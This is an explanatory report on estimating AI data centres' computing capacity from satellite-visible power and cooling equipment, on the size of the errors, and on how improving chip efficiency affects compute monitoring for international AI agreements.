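# Do more efficient AI chips undermine monitoring by data-centre size and power use?

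## What can power use and building size reveal about AI training?

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The computers use a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the buildings need large power connections and cooling plants. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An observer with no access to a site can therefore estimate how much electricity it can use, and from that how much computing power it holds.

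Several groups depend on this inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced a public database of large AI data centres in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database began with 13 American sites and has since grown to 99. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage in December 2026 at 46% of the world's AI computing, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what ordinary satellite photographs can establish about two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. People who draft international agreements on AI also rely on building size and power use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring of electricity consumption.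 Verification became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for coordination on the speed of AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, since anyone who agrees to slow down will want to know whether the others have.

Computing capacity is hard to estimate from power use or building size because the relationship keeps changing. Each generation of chips does more work per watt and needs less floor space for the same work, so a building of a given size can hold more computing capacity every year.

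### Chips, operations and watts

Developers train AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster that probably trained OpenAI's GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It puts the training compute of xAI's later model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That cluster would have needed a little over two years at full speed to train Grok 4.

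Speed also depends on how many bits represent each number, usually 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but allows more operations for the same electricity. On Nvidia's H100 chip, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so it expresses a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit performance. One H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

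A figure for performance per watt (FLOP/s per watt) means little without the number format and the equipment the watts cover. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They took this figure from an Nvidia server datasheet, so it includes the processors, memory and networking around the accelerators but not the building's cooling. The chips alone would draw 70 MW at 700 W each, the figure given in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for the remaining computing equipment, which gives IT power, the electrical capacity that serves all the computing equipment. Facility power is IT power plus cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's default estimate of facility power is 1.2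 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else.

Applied to 100,000 H100s, these ratios give the following.

| What the watts cover | Power | Peak 8-bit performance per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW | 2.8 trillion FLOP/s |
| Servers | 130 MW | 1.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | about 150 MW | 1.3 trillion FLOP/s |
| Whole site (facility power) | about 180 to 210 MW | about 1 trillion FLOP/s |

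The same chips look more than two and a half times as efficient in the top row as in the bottom row.

### Why training needs large, hot buildings

Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would take about 400,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. A developer who wants the result in months has to run tens of thousands of accelerators at once. The accelerators exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together in racks. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet that is a little over two metres tall and covers roughly half a square metre of floor. Its processors use more than 100 kW, while a rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kW. Engineers measure this concentration of power use, called power density, in watts per rack or per square metre of floor.

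Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from so small a space. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water. The water then flows out of the computer hall to cooling equipment that must be exposed to outside air. This may be a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over refrigerant coils. From above, both look like rectangular units with fans on top.

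Power use also leaves visible signs. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. The largest sites need as much power as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power as of November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Because such sites need so much power, the draft treaty relies on transmission lines to help reveal them. Public satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which have comparable demand.

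### From watts to training compute

Four quantities link the electricity supply of a site to the training that it can do:

**training compute = IT power × performance per watt × utilisation × time**

Multiplying a site's IT power by performance per watt gives its peak speed in FLOP/s. A real training run achieves only a share of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or standing idle after faults. Multiplying the peak speed by utilisation and by the length of the run in seconds gives the total FLOP. For the 100,000 H100s, 150 MW at 1.3 trillion FLOP/s per watt gives a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If utilisation is 40% and the run lasts 100 days (both illustrative assumptions), the total is about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is reasonably close to the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI believes was trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

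An outsider can estimate only the first of the four terms, and only roughly. Cooling equipment, building permits and generators all indicate how much power a site can use, but Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Analysts have to assume a figure for performance per watt unless the company discloses its chips. Photographs of a roof don't show which accelerators are underneath, so analysts infer the type from the owner and the opening date. The number format and utilisation depend on software and can't be observed from outside. Analysts can use construction images to date a building's opening, but not the start or end of a training run. Epoch AI also warns that a whole site need not serve a single run, as it may be doing many jobs for several customers.

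The effects of these unknowns multiply. The same 150 MW of H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation over 50 days, and ten times as much at 50% over 200 days. An estimate of IT power is therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on computation than for measuring how much took place. The operator cannot have done more computation than the best available chips could do on that power supply at full speed.

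But the ceiling on how much computing power a given power supply can support rises with every generation of chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt, compared with about 675 per megawatt for H100s. Some of the chip data for Abilene are estimates, so the ratio is also an estimate, but on these numbers the power needed for 100,000 H100s can now run chips equivalent to about 185,000.

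Building size is used one step before the formula, to estimate IT power, which is floor area multiplied by power density. Starting from building size therefore means guessing one more unknown, the power density, than starting from the cooling plant.

### Finding sites, sizing them and checking what they do

Discussions of "monitoring" often conflate three tasks that require quite different evidence: detecting unauthorised data centres, detecting unauthorised training at known data centres, and estimating the capacity of a known site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates the first two. Most published work addresses the third.

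Finding unknown sites is the hardest task. The searcher has to tell a data centre from every other building in a region, which the method can no longer do below a certain size, called the detection floor. A Federation of American Scientists study concludes that imagery is poorly suited to identifying even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic to anyone who does not already know the location. Epoch AI's practice is consistent with this, since it usually starts from a news story or a company announcement and turns to satellite images afterwards. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. This works well when there is a news story, but a government that hides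 a site will try to prevent one.

Imagery is much more reliable when the location is known. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion around August. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site when its permits allowed for 15. Overhead images settled both disputes because the steel and the turbines stood in the open. To estimate computing capacity from the turbines, an analyst would still need a figure for the chips' performance per watt.

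Checking activity at declared sites is different because the operator has told an inspector what is inside and may have let the inspector install a meter. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting", in which the inspector compares a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips and treats any excess as a possible sign of undeclared chips. They consider this difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and other computing. Confirming that a site is switched off is far easier. Wasil and colleagues also propose estimating the number of FLOP from the energy that reaches a site, but they concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Inspectors might also be able to recognise training from the pattern of a site's power draw over time, though the evidence in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) comes mainly from synthetic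 data.

More efficient chips hinder some of these jobs more than others. An inspector with a reliable list of chips knows their performance per watt and can update the figure when the operator changes the hardware. An analyst estimating the computing power of a known site has to guess the chip generation, and a wrong guess throws the estimate off by the difference between generations. Searching for hidden sites is harder still, because each year more computing fits in a site too small to detect, and more careful calculation does not make such sites easier to find.

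### Following the frontier and enforcing a threshold

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If whole servers improved at the same pace, computing that needs 130 MW of servers one year would need about 80 MW the next. However, they expect the largest data centres to keep needing large amounts of power by default. Power use can stay high because frontier developers do not hold their computing constant and can use better chips to do more computing on a large power supply. Someone who needs only a fixed amount of computing can instead move into a smaller building.

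Which of these matters depends on what the monitoring is for. Investors and energy planners may want to know who has the most computing, and where. That information can also serve AI policy, because whoever has the most computing will tend to have the most capable systems, even as efficiency gains spread to everyone. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. A policy concerned with the most advanced systems of the day might therefore require monitoring only a fairly small number of very large sites, since missing a modest one would matter little.

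An agreement with a compute threshold has no such tolerance. The threshold is an amount of training compute in FLOP, or of computing capacity in FLOP/s, above which a rule applies. Existing proposals set it at widely different levels. Koopmanschap and Barten count the search for hidden capacity as successful only if every facility above the threshold is known. They found that the proposals they compared do not assess whether the detection methods keep working as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. A site just above a fixed threshold needs less power with each generation of chips, even though the rule and the danger it addresses stay the same.

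More efficient chips could therefore undermine monitoring in two ways. Power use and building size might no longer identify the largest AI sites, or they might no longer identify every site above a fixed amount of computing.

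## How is computing capacity estimated from power and cooling, and how large are the errors?

To estimate a site's computing capacity, analysts convert visible equipment to megawatts, then megawatts to chips. More efficient chips mainly make the second conversion less reliable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, models data centres using satellite images, but according to the Federation of American Scientists it sells the results to companies and keeps the model private. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, so outsiders can examine the errors.

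### Finding a site and collecting evidence

Epoch AI finds sites through news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases. It finds some by chance, as when its staff came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI generally includes a site if it will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete. It uses a lower threshold outside the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

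The share of AI computing capacity that Epoch AI has located has grown quickly. In March 2026 it had found 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, about 26% of the 20.2 million that it estimated chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September, and the figure for December is 46%. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them. Much of the missing capacity could be in the many data centres below 100 MW, which are harder to find. This gap matters most to anyone enforcing a compute threshold low enough to apply to a 50 MW site.

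Once the analysts have a location, they buy satellite images or commission new ones. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires an image with pixels of 30 cm or less.

Permits provide some information that the images don't. In the United States, a data centre with diesel backup generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size their backup power to carry the whole site, and the generators' total capacity is then a fair guide to peak demand. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permits also describe plans, which change, and some local governments don't put them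 online.

Companies sometimes disclose their power capacity or chip numbers. Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI has six sources that imply between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on an estimate of 147 MW.

### From fans to megawatts

For many sites the main evidence is the cooling plant. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas then turn cooling capacity into power:

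**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the plant also removes, so cooling capacity should be somewhat larger than IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a whole facility's electricity use to that of its computing equipment, and operators usually report it as a yearly average. Epoch AI instead uses the ratio of the facility's power capacity to that of its computing equipment, which tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 for facility power are capacity ratios.

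Epoch AI's worked example is a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to predict a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's prediction.

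This is a close match, but only for the capacity of the towers. The convention assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C on each pass, so it gives a nominal rating rather than a measurement of heat from the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each completed building at the site at 79 MW. With a multiplier of 1.2, facility power would be about 95 MW per building, less than half of what the seven towers could cool. Google may have installed spare towers, or it may run all of the towers well below their rating. If 79 MW is right, an analyst who applied the general formula to the seven towers would estimate more than twice the building's actual IT power.

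### How far off the power estimates are

Epoch AI describes its estimates of cooling capacity as near-perfect in the two cases where it has obtained the true figure. At other sites, it compared the model's predictions with a reference value, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the same reference data, so these sites don't provide an independent test. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Much larger errors are possible because, according to manufacturers' specifications, the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Overall, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT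 power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 100 MW, that means between 71 and 140 MW, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it applied its model for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW. The units were in fact air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat for their size because they evaporate no water. Epoch AI considered 1.5 GW unrealistic for a building of that size, so floor area was a useful check on the cooling estimate.

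Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Each can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as power density rises, but one of the two largest AI data centres in the world uses it today. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes this 1,037 MW site, which cools its chips directly with air. The estimate for the site therefore has to rely on regulatory filings, images of the buildings and outside reporting.

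Cooling equipment can also be hidden in more ordinary ways. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that power consumption, chip type and chip quantity are all difficult to determine from satellite images. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but their objection still stands for chip type and quantity.

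Analysts must also estimate when a building starts operating. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's analysts looked for parked cars and for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. They use rules of thumb where no fans are visible. At New Carlisle, they assumed that the two newest buildings would open about five months after their roofs were finished, then added four months because other equipment was incomplete.

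However, a finished building may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimated that Stargate Abilene had 600 MW running from 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW was running on 22 April. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it moved the 600 MW milestone to late May. Its estimate of the site's eventual capacity was sound, but its estimate of operating capacity was three times too high for several weeks. The same month, an industry expert told Epoch AI that it had counted the wrong buildings at Meta Prometheus, including a tent that was not for AI. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's eventual capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

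### From megawatts to chips

The second conversion is straightforward when the operator discloses its chips, because data sheets give the peak 8-bit speed of each type. The divisor is the speed of one H100:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)**

A chip count also gives a better estimate of power than the cooling plant does:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

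The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. One example is the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The company's registration document for a stock-market listing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers, so IT power is 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per processor, the cluster comes to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

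Usually the chips are unknown, and Epoch AI has to work backwards from power:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)**

Server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates it for Nvidia's products from data sheets. For other makers, it replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. It therefore assumes by default that servers with Google, Amazon or Huawei chips use the same share of their power for AI chips as that rack does.

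The formula still requires knowing which type of chip a site uses. Epoch AI infers this from estimates of which chips each company owned over time, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of v6e and v7 TPUs. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

Assuming the wrong chip can cause a large error in estimated computing capacity. Suppose an analyst correctly estimated the IT power of the first Colossus 2 cluster at 239 MW but wrongly assumed that the site used H100s. At about 1.5 kW of IT power per H100, the analyst would estimate its capacity at about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which is 42% too low.

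### What a megawatt stands for at different sites

Dividing a site's IT power by its H100-equivalents gives the power per unit of computing capacity. The table shows this for five sites. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site pages already mentioned, and the entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. In each row, the power and H100-equivalent figures apply to the same date.

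| Site | Date | Accelerators (estimated or disclosed) | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 18 August 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| New Carlisle | 19 October 2026 | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Google Omaha | 30 June 2026 | several generations of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW |
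| Colossus 2 | 15 June 2026 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Lake Mariner | 31 October 2026 | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 kW |

Power and capacity estimates need to be from the same date because sites grow so fast. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.84 kW each, practically the same as in June. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the site, which belongs with this later power estimate. Dividing the earlier 946 MW by that figure would give about 0.6 kW, which is too low.

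On these figures, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity, and nearly three times as much as Lake Mariner. The age of the sites explains little of this difference, since a building at Horinger opened in August 2026, two months after the June expansion at Colossus 2. An analyst who knew only the opening dates would expect Horinger to have the more efficient chips, so analysts must also know whose chips each site uses.

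The ratio of power to computing capacity can differ even between sites assumed to use the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia where Epoch AI also assumes Ascend 910C chips, and its figures work out at 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Unoccupied racks may explain part of the difference from Horinger, because Epoch AI reduces its chip count there to reflect a report that only about 76% of racks in the area are occupied.

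IT power per H100-equivalent can vary as much within one site as between countries. Epoch AI lists the same IT power, 79 MW, for each of the three completed buildings at Google Omaha. But it estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024, added 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third, in 2026, about 111,000. The site averages 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, but the buildings range from about 2 kW in the first to 0.7 kW in the third.

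Ranking sites by power can therefore put them in the wrong order. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, yet Colossus 2 had 36% more computing capacity. Anyone following the frontier would have noticed both sites, but someone using power alone to judge which company had the most computing capacity at a single site would have picked the wrong company. Epoch AI revised its figures for Colossus 2 a few days later, and the site then ranked first on both measures.

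If a site's chips are completely unknown, the two errors combine. When its estimated IT power is 100 MW, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW. Its computing capacity could then range from 34,000 H100-equivalents, at 71 MW with chips like those at Horinger, to 195,000, at 140 MW with chips like those at Lake Mariner. Most of that nearly sixfold range comes from the difference in chips.

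Epoch AI's stated errors for computing capacity are much smaller, because it usually has a good idea of who owns the chips. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time for sites that have held the record for computing capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 for the rest. The 1.5 figure looks optimistic. If power alone can be off by a factor of 1.4, and errors in power and chip type are independent, then a total error of 1.5 requires the error from chip type to be only about a factor of 1.25.

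The chip error was much larger than that at Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China. Epoch AI had assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips, but on 6 November 2026 it revised this to a mixture of Huawei chips and Nvidia's less powerful H20. IT power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. This suggests that the 80% range is too narrow where analysts know little about the owner's purchases, although one revision doesn't refute the range, since an 80% range should miss about one time in five. A verifier would most need the estimate at sites where purchases are poorly known.

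### Why these estimates cannot test power as a measure

Epoch AI's database is a poor test of how well power predicts computing capacity, because Epoch AI calculated most of the computing figures from power. A plot of H100-equivalents against megawatts for all 99 sites would follow a line quite closely, but it would mostly reproduce Epoch AI's assumptions about chips.

The same problem affects the table above. The 2.1 kW figure for Horinger results largely from assuming that the site uses Ascend chips, and the contrast between the first and third buildings at Omaha comes from assuming that they use different generations of TPU. These assumptions are reasonable, and the large differences between chips are real, but the ratios are not measurements of what the sites contain.

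Epoch AI's older database, which covers more than 500 clusters of AI chips, does not provide an independent check on these estimates. It sometimes has a power figure from the owner, but otherwise Epoch AI estimates power from the number of chips, which is the same calculation in reverse. The records of who owns which chips are not fully independent either, because those for xAI come from Epoch AI's analysis of xAI's data centres and those for Amazon come partly from its analysis of Amazon's. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of those records to infer chip types.

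Testing these estimates properly requires a site where both the chips and the power have been disclosed, and Colossus 2 is one of the few. The company's filing covers about 440,000 processors in three stages, with at least 830 MW of "compute power" in total. Epoch AI takes this phrase to exclude some of the computing equipment, so it adds 14% to get 946 MW. Using its cooling model, it independently estimates about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW. The cooling estimate is 10% below the figure based on the filing, well within the stated error. The gap would be smaller if "compute power" already included all the computing equipment, so the comparison can't confirm Epoch AI's reading of the phrase.

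Colossus 2 is good evidence that outside observers can estimate the power of a large site with visible cooling. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate its computing capacity, because the company had already told them which chips it used. New Carlisle offers a partial check of capacity estimates. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI found consistent with its estimate for the seven buildings then open. But observers already knew which chips to expect, because Amazon designs them and had been open about using them there. A more realistic test of verification would estimate the capacity of an operator that had disclosed nothing, then compare the estimate with an inspection.

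## How fast is computing per watt improving?

AI chips' computation per watt has been growing by about 30% a year when the number format stays the same, though published estimates range from 26% to 60%. Computing that takes 100 MW now would take 27 MW in five years at 30% annual growth, but less than 10 MW at 60%. Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate measures. Some cover chips and others whole sites, and the highest probably results from confusing performance per watt with performance per chip.

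### The published estimates

The most familiar figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a doubling time of about three years, or 26% a year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), last updated in November, repeats the figure of 40% a year but also says that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. The two figures conflict, because doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Other figures in the overview are closer to the slower rate. Computation per watt on Nvidia's chips roughly tripled between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, which is 32% a year. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, also 32% a year, and the overview says that performance per watt has improved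 at about the same rate. So 40% looks somewhat high for recent chips, although Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives it as the current rate.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the computing per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose 34% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. The paper's measure is each system's peak 16-bit speed divided by the power requirement of the whole facility, including cooling. The trend is based on 57 systems, from a dataset of about 500, that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between the start of 2019 and early 2025.

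The paper's headline figures seem to give a lower rate, 1.25 a year, because performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and power by 2.0. Most of the gap is due to rounding. Pilz and colleagues also report that power doubled every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year, and 2.5 ÷ 1.9 is 1.32.

The choice of systems affects the estimate more than rounding does. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus. It had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019, and needed about 23 times as much power, so efficiency improved by only about 15% a year between the two. Colossus was still running H100s and the closely related H200s, a chip design from 2022. Two systems are a poor basis for a trend, and an extrapolation from a pair of famous sites is likely to be wrong by about this much.

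Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.6 times a year is well outside the confidence interval. They attribute it to Epoch AI, which does publish that growth rate, but for performance per chip. Pilz and colleagues also found growth of 1.6 times a year per chip in the leading systems, but only 1.34 times per watt. A chip can get faster by drawing more power, so growth per chip is a poor guide to growth per watt. The most likely explanation seems to be a mix-up between the two. The difference matters a great deal for a verifier, as the last column below shows.

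| Source | Growth per year | What it covers | Power needed in five years for computing that takes 100 MW now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 1.26× | Chips | 31 MW |
| Epoch AI, 2026, from its doubling time | 1.29× | Leading chips | 28 MW |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.34× | Whole facilities, 16-bit | 23 MW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.40× | Leading chips | 19 MW |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1.6× | Given as per watt, probably per chip | 9.5 MW |

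Except for the last row, the estimates are hard to tell apart statistically. The confidence interval for whole facilities contains both later Epoch AI rates and, only just, the older one.

### What the data sheets give

The table below uses Nvidia's data sheets to compare three generations of its chips. The speeds are peaks without "sparsity". Makers often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern, so Epoch AI halves the advertised speed of the H100. The last three columns are in trillions of FLOP/s per watt of chip power.

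| Chip | Released | Chip power | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Per watt, 16-bit | Per watt, 8-bit | Per watt, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 312 trillion | 0.78 | none | none |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 989 trillion | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2,250 trillion | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |

At 16 bits, performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 from the A100 to the H100 and by 1.6 from the H100 to the B200, or 30% a year over the four years. Speed per chip rose faster, sevenfold in the same period or 64% a year, because the B200 draws two and a half times as much power as the A100. These three chips therefore reproduce both annual growth factors, 1.3 for performance per watt and 1.6 for speed per chip.

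The second step was smaller than the first. With only two steps to compare, this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

The trend also depends on whether it is drawn through the most efficient chips or the chips that most developers buy. In October 2024, the most efficient 16-bit accelerator in Epoch AI's data was MTIA, a chip that Meta designs for itself, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The B200 was much more efficient than the H100 but barely more efficient than MTIA.

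Extending the table to other makers is harder, because it requires a speed and a chip power measured on the same basis. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 accelerators, mostly from data sheets, and often leaves columns empty for lack of information. When Nvidia presented its Rubin generation in 2025, it claimed that a Rubin rack had 3.3 times the 8-bit speed of a rack from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The efficiency gain can't be calculated from that claim without knowing how much power each rack draws. For Google's and Huawei's chips, the estimates of power per H100-equivalent at individual sites are a rough substitute. By these estimates, Google's TPU v7 is nearly three times as efficient as Huawei's Ascend.

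### How much comes from shorter numbers

Measured progress is much faster if the number format changes between generations. From the A100 at 16 bits to the B200 at 8 bits, computing per watt rose by a factor of 5.8 in four years, or 55% a year. With the B200 at 4 bits, the factor is 11.5, or 84% a year. At any one format, the hardware improves by 30% a year, and the rest of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

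Older data show the same split between gains from number formats and gains from other sources. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply the large grids of numbers that AI models use.

Whether to count these gains depends on which number formats developers use for training. According to Pilz and colleagues, training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025, and partly to 8-bit. Epoch AI thinks most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. The evidence for 4-bit frontier training is weaker. Epoch AI lists 4-bit numbers among today's common formats, but that description covers both training and running models.

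A change of number format is hard to detect from outside because nothing at the site has to change. An operator with 100,000 H100s who switches a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed with the same chips and power supply. A verifier who assumed 16 bits would underestimate that speed by a factor of two, which is more than the whole hardware gain in computing per watt from the H100 to the B200.

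Developers can halve the size of number formats only a few more times. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. If frontier training is at 8 bits today, a complete move to 4 would give one more doubling on chips that support it. Forecasts that extend the 55% or 84% rate assume that developers will keep halving the format every few years, which would soon become impossible.

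Some measures remove the effect of number format. To compare chips bought in different years, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16.

### Do whole sites improve as fast as chips?

AI chips account for only about 40% of the power used in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also puts their share at less than half, with cooling using a significant part of the rest. If chips became twice as efficient but everything else at a site used the same power per unit of computing, a 100 MW site would still need 80 MW to do the same amount of computing. Most of the gain would be lost unless the other processors, network and cooling improved too.

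Chips that use fewer watts need less cooling and fewer power supplies, so much of the other equipment shrinks with them. Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement in AI supercomputers to new chips. They used industry-wide figures for cooling and other building overheads, which were already close to the minimum, so reducing them improved efficiency by less than 5% a year. Where a site's power was unknown, they assumed that chips take a fixed share of the power for computing equipment. They did this for many sites, so their data can't show whether networks and other processors have improved as fast as the chips.

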